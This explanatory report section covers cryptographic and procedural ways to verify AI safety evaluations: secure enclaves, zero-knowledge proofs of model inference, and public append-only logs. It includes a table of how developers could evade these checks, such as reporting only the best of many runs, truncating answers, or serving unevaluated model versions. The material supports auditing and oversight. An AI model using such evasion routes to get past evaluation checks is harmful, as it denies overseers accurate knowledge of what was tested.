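Getting people to agree may take longer than running the computation. In 2024, OpenMined rehearsed the process with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, using five rows of a biology dataset and GPT-2, an old public model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the rehearsal took 28 minutes, with just over one minute spent moving the files and running the test. The US standards agency NIST also plans to run evaluations with OpenMined's software.

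### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check the result of a computation without seeing its private inputs. It relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. The developer writes the model's calculation as a long list of additions, multiplications and table lookups, then encodes the values from every step as a polynomial. The developer also publishes a commitment, a short value that prevents them from changing the polynomial later. Checking the calculation then reduces to checking whether two polynomials are equal.

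Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the verifier picks a point at random from *q* possibilities, a false calculation therefore passes with a probability of at most:

*d*/*q*

For a degree of one billion and 2¹²⁸ possible points, that is about 3 in 10³⁰. Real systems combine many such checks. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the values it reveals provide no information about the weights.

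*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to evaluations. The developer runs the model on each question and generates a proof that weights with the digest H(*W*) produce the model's answer. It can then combine the proofs into one and publish it with the score and H(*W*). Anyone can check the proof without the weights, and the developer can keep individual answers private. Unlike an enclave, this method can't hide the questions from the developer, because the developer has to run the model on them.

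The developer also has to prove the scoring. Comparing a multiple-choice answer with an answer key is simple, but if a second AI model grades the answers to harmful requests, the developer has to prove that model's calculations as well. South and colleagues note that proving the results of a coding test, in which a computer runs code the model wrote, is much harder.

### Proving costs for larger models

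In 2024 the method was far too slow for commercial models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one inference, which produces a single token, by a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. At that rate, proving one-token answers to 300 biology questions would have taken nearly ten days, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000 times as many parameters as that model.

Newer systems are much faster:

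| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

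The zkLLM measurement comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The FlashProve figures come from a competing paper, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Anthropic tested FlashProve, its own system, on a Meta model with public weights, not on Claude. By default, each proof checks one token of the model's answer, which suits multiple-choice questions. If each of the 300 biology questions fits within 1,024 tokens, proving all 300 would take about 46 minutes on one H100 chip.

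Sable proves a complete 4,096-token answer for about 6.4 cents. A full set of 1,600 items of that length would cost about $100 and take 41 hours on one GPU, so cost is no longer a serious obstacle for a model of this size. But Sable isn't a zero-knowledge system, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal private weights. With one proof per item, the invented developer would reach that number after about 12 full sets.

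FlashProve and Sable also change the model. They replace its floating-point calculation with one that uses only whole numbers, because floating-point rounding can depend on the chip and on how many requests it is handling. In one test, Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number version is another stand-in for the released model unless the developer also serves it to users.

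### Public append-only logs

Anyone can read a public append-only log, and others can detect if someone deletes or rewrites an entry. The log's operator computes a digest of every entry, joins the digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and continues until one value, the root, remains. Changing any old entry would change the root, which the operator signs and publishes with the number of entries.

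The operator can show that a log of eight entries contains a particular record by supplying just three other digests, from which a verifier can recompute the root. For a million entries, 20 are enough. A similarly short proof shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent organizations should compare the roots they receive.

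A log can also establish the order of events. Suppose the hypothetical developer enters the digest of an evaluation record on Monday and releases the model on Wednesday. If others saved Monday's root, the developer can later show the record and prove that it existed before the release. To show that a run began after a certain time, the evaluation program can include the log's latest root in the record, because nobody could have known the root earlier.

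Digests of short results need extra protection. There are only 1,001 possible counts of harmful answers in 1,000 requests, so a competitor could compute the digest of each and find the match. To prevent this, the developer appends a long random number to the result before computing the digest, and later reveals both.

The developer should log its limits and exemptions in the same way. An entry in xAI's log could have shown when the company exempted coding models from its honesty limit.

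### Four failures

None of the three methods catches every way an evaluation can go wrong:

| Failure | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Public log alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score comes from the wrong model | Detectable from the digest | Detectable from the digest | Not detectable, because the log accepts any digest |
| Only 120 of the 200 cyber items ran | Detectable if the statement covers the full list of items | Detectable if the proof covers the full list | Detectable only if the log holds the full list and every result |
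| The developer ran the test five times and reported the best result | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable if every run makes an entry before it starts |
| Users received a version that the developer never entered | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable |

In the first row, the digest has to cover the whole manifest, not just the weights. Each answer also has to be complete. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof is still valid if the developer cuts an answer short, so an answer that becomes harmful halfway through could look safe.

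Developers can be tempted to report only their best results. Trask and colleagues cite a leading lab that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published only the top scorer. The earlier candidate with a 13% chance of passing a single run would have about a 98% chance of passing at least one of 27 runs if each used new questions. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof would correctly confirm that passing result even if the developer left out the failed runs.

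The enclave's program can expose the other 26 by logging each run and starting it only after receiving confirmation of the log entry. A developer that already has the questions could still test variants on ordinary servers, then run the enclave evaluation only on those that did well. An outside evaluator should therefore hold the questions, and can also count the runs.

Sable also fixes the randomness by taking the random numbers used to choose each token from a seed that the developer doesn't control. Every run with the same model, questions and seed gives identical answers, so the developer gains nothing by repeating it. The developer could change the weights slightly and try again, but the new digest would appear in the log as another version.

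### Connecting the proof to the served system

The last failure is the hardest to detect because each proof covers only one run. Genuine enclave statements for 34 of the hypothetical developer's 40 versions wouldn't reveal the other six, just as an auditor couldn't find them by starting from the evaluation records.

To close this gap, the servers have to check the log. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the served model also runs in an enclave. Before loading the model, the enclave fetches the audit statement from the log, and it stops if the model's digest differs from the one in the statement. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links the model, its audit score, the prompt and the answer.

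For safety evaluations, the enclave would also have to compare the whole manifest, since none of the invented developer's six gaps involved new weights. Microsoft already has part of what is needed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Azure's confidential inference service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Approval doesn't mean anyone evaluated those versions for safety, but a developer could require a complete evaluation record before approving a version.

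Users' software would also have to reject answers that lack a valid statement. Otherwise, the developer could send some requests to ordinary servers. Similarly, Chrome and Safari reject new website certificates that come without signed promises from public logs to list them, which gives certificate issuers a strong reason to log every one.

South and colleagues propose a cheaper approach, in which users challenge the developer to prove where particular answers came from. If 0.8% of answers came from an unevaluated version, 373 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. At Sable's price for 4,096 tokens, the challenges would cost about $24. In the yes-or-no example from the previous section, comparing answers statistically would take about 1.3 million answers from each source.

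A developer that used a different version could still pass a challenge if the evaluated version would have given the same answer. South and colleagues acknowledge that a later proof shows only that the developer has a model that can produce the answer, not that it used that model at the time. Challenges therefore work better on long answers than on a single "yes", provided the developer must use a seed it didn't choose.

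The proof would also have to cover a system prompt the developer wants to keep secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes single-answer proofs that keep the system prompt hidden and don't require the developer to change how it serves the model. One such proof took 450 seconds for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only about 0.6 billion parameters.
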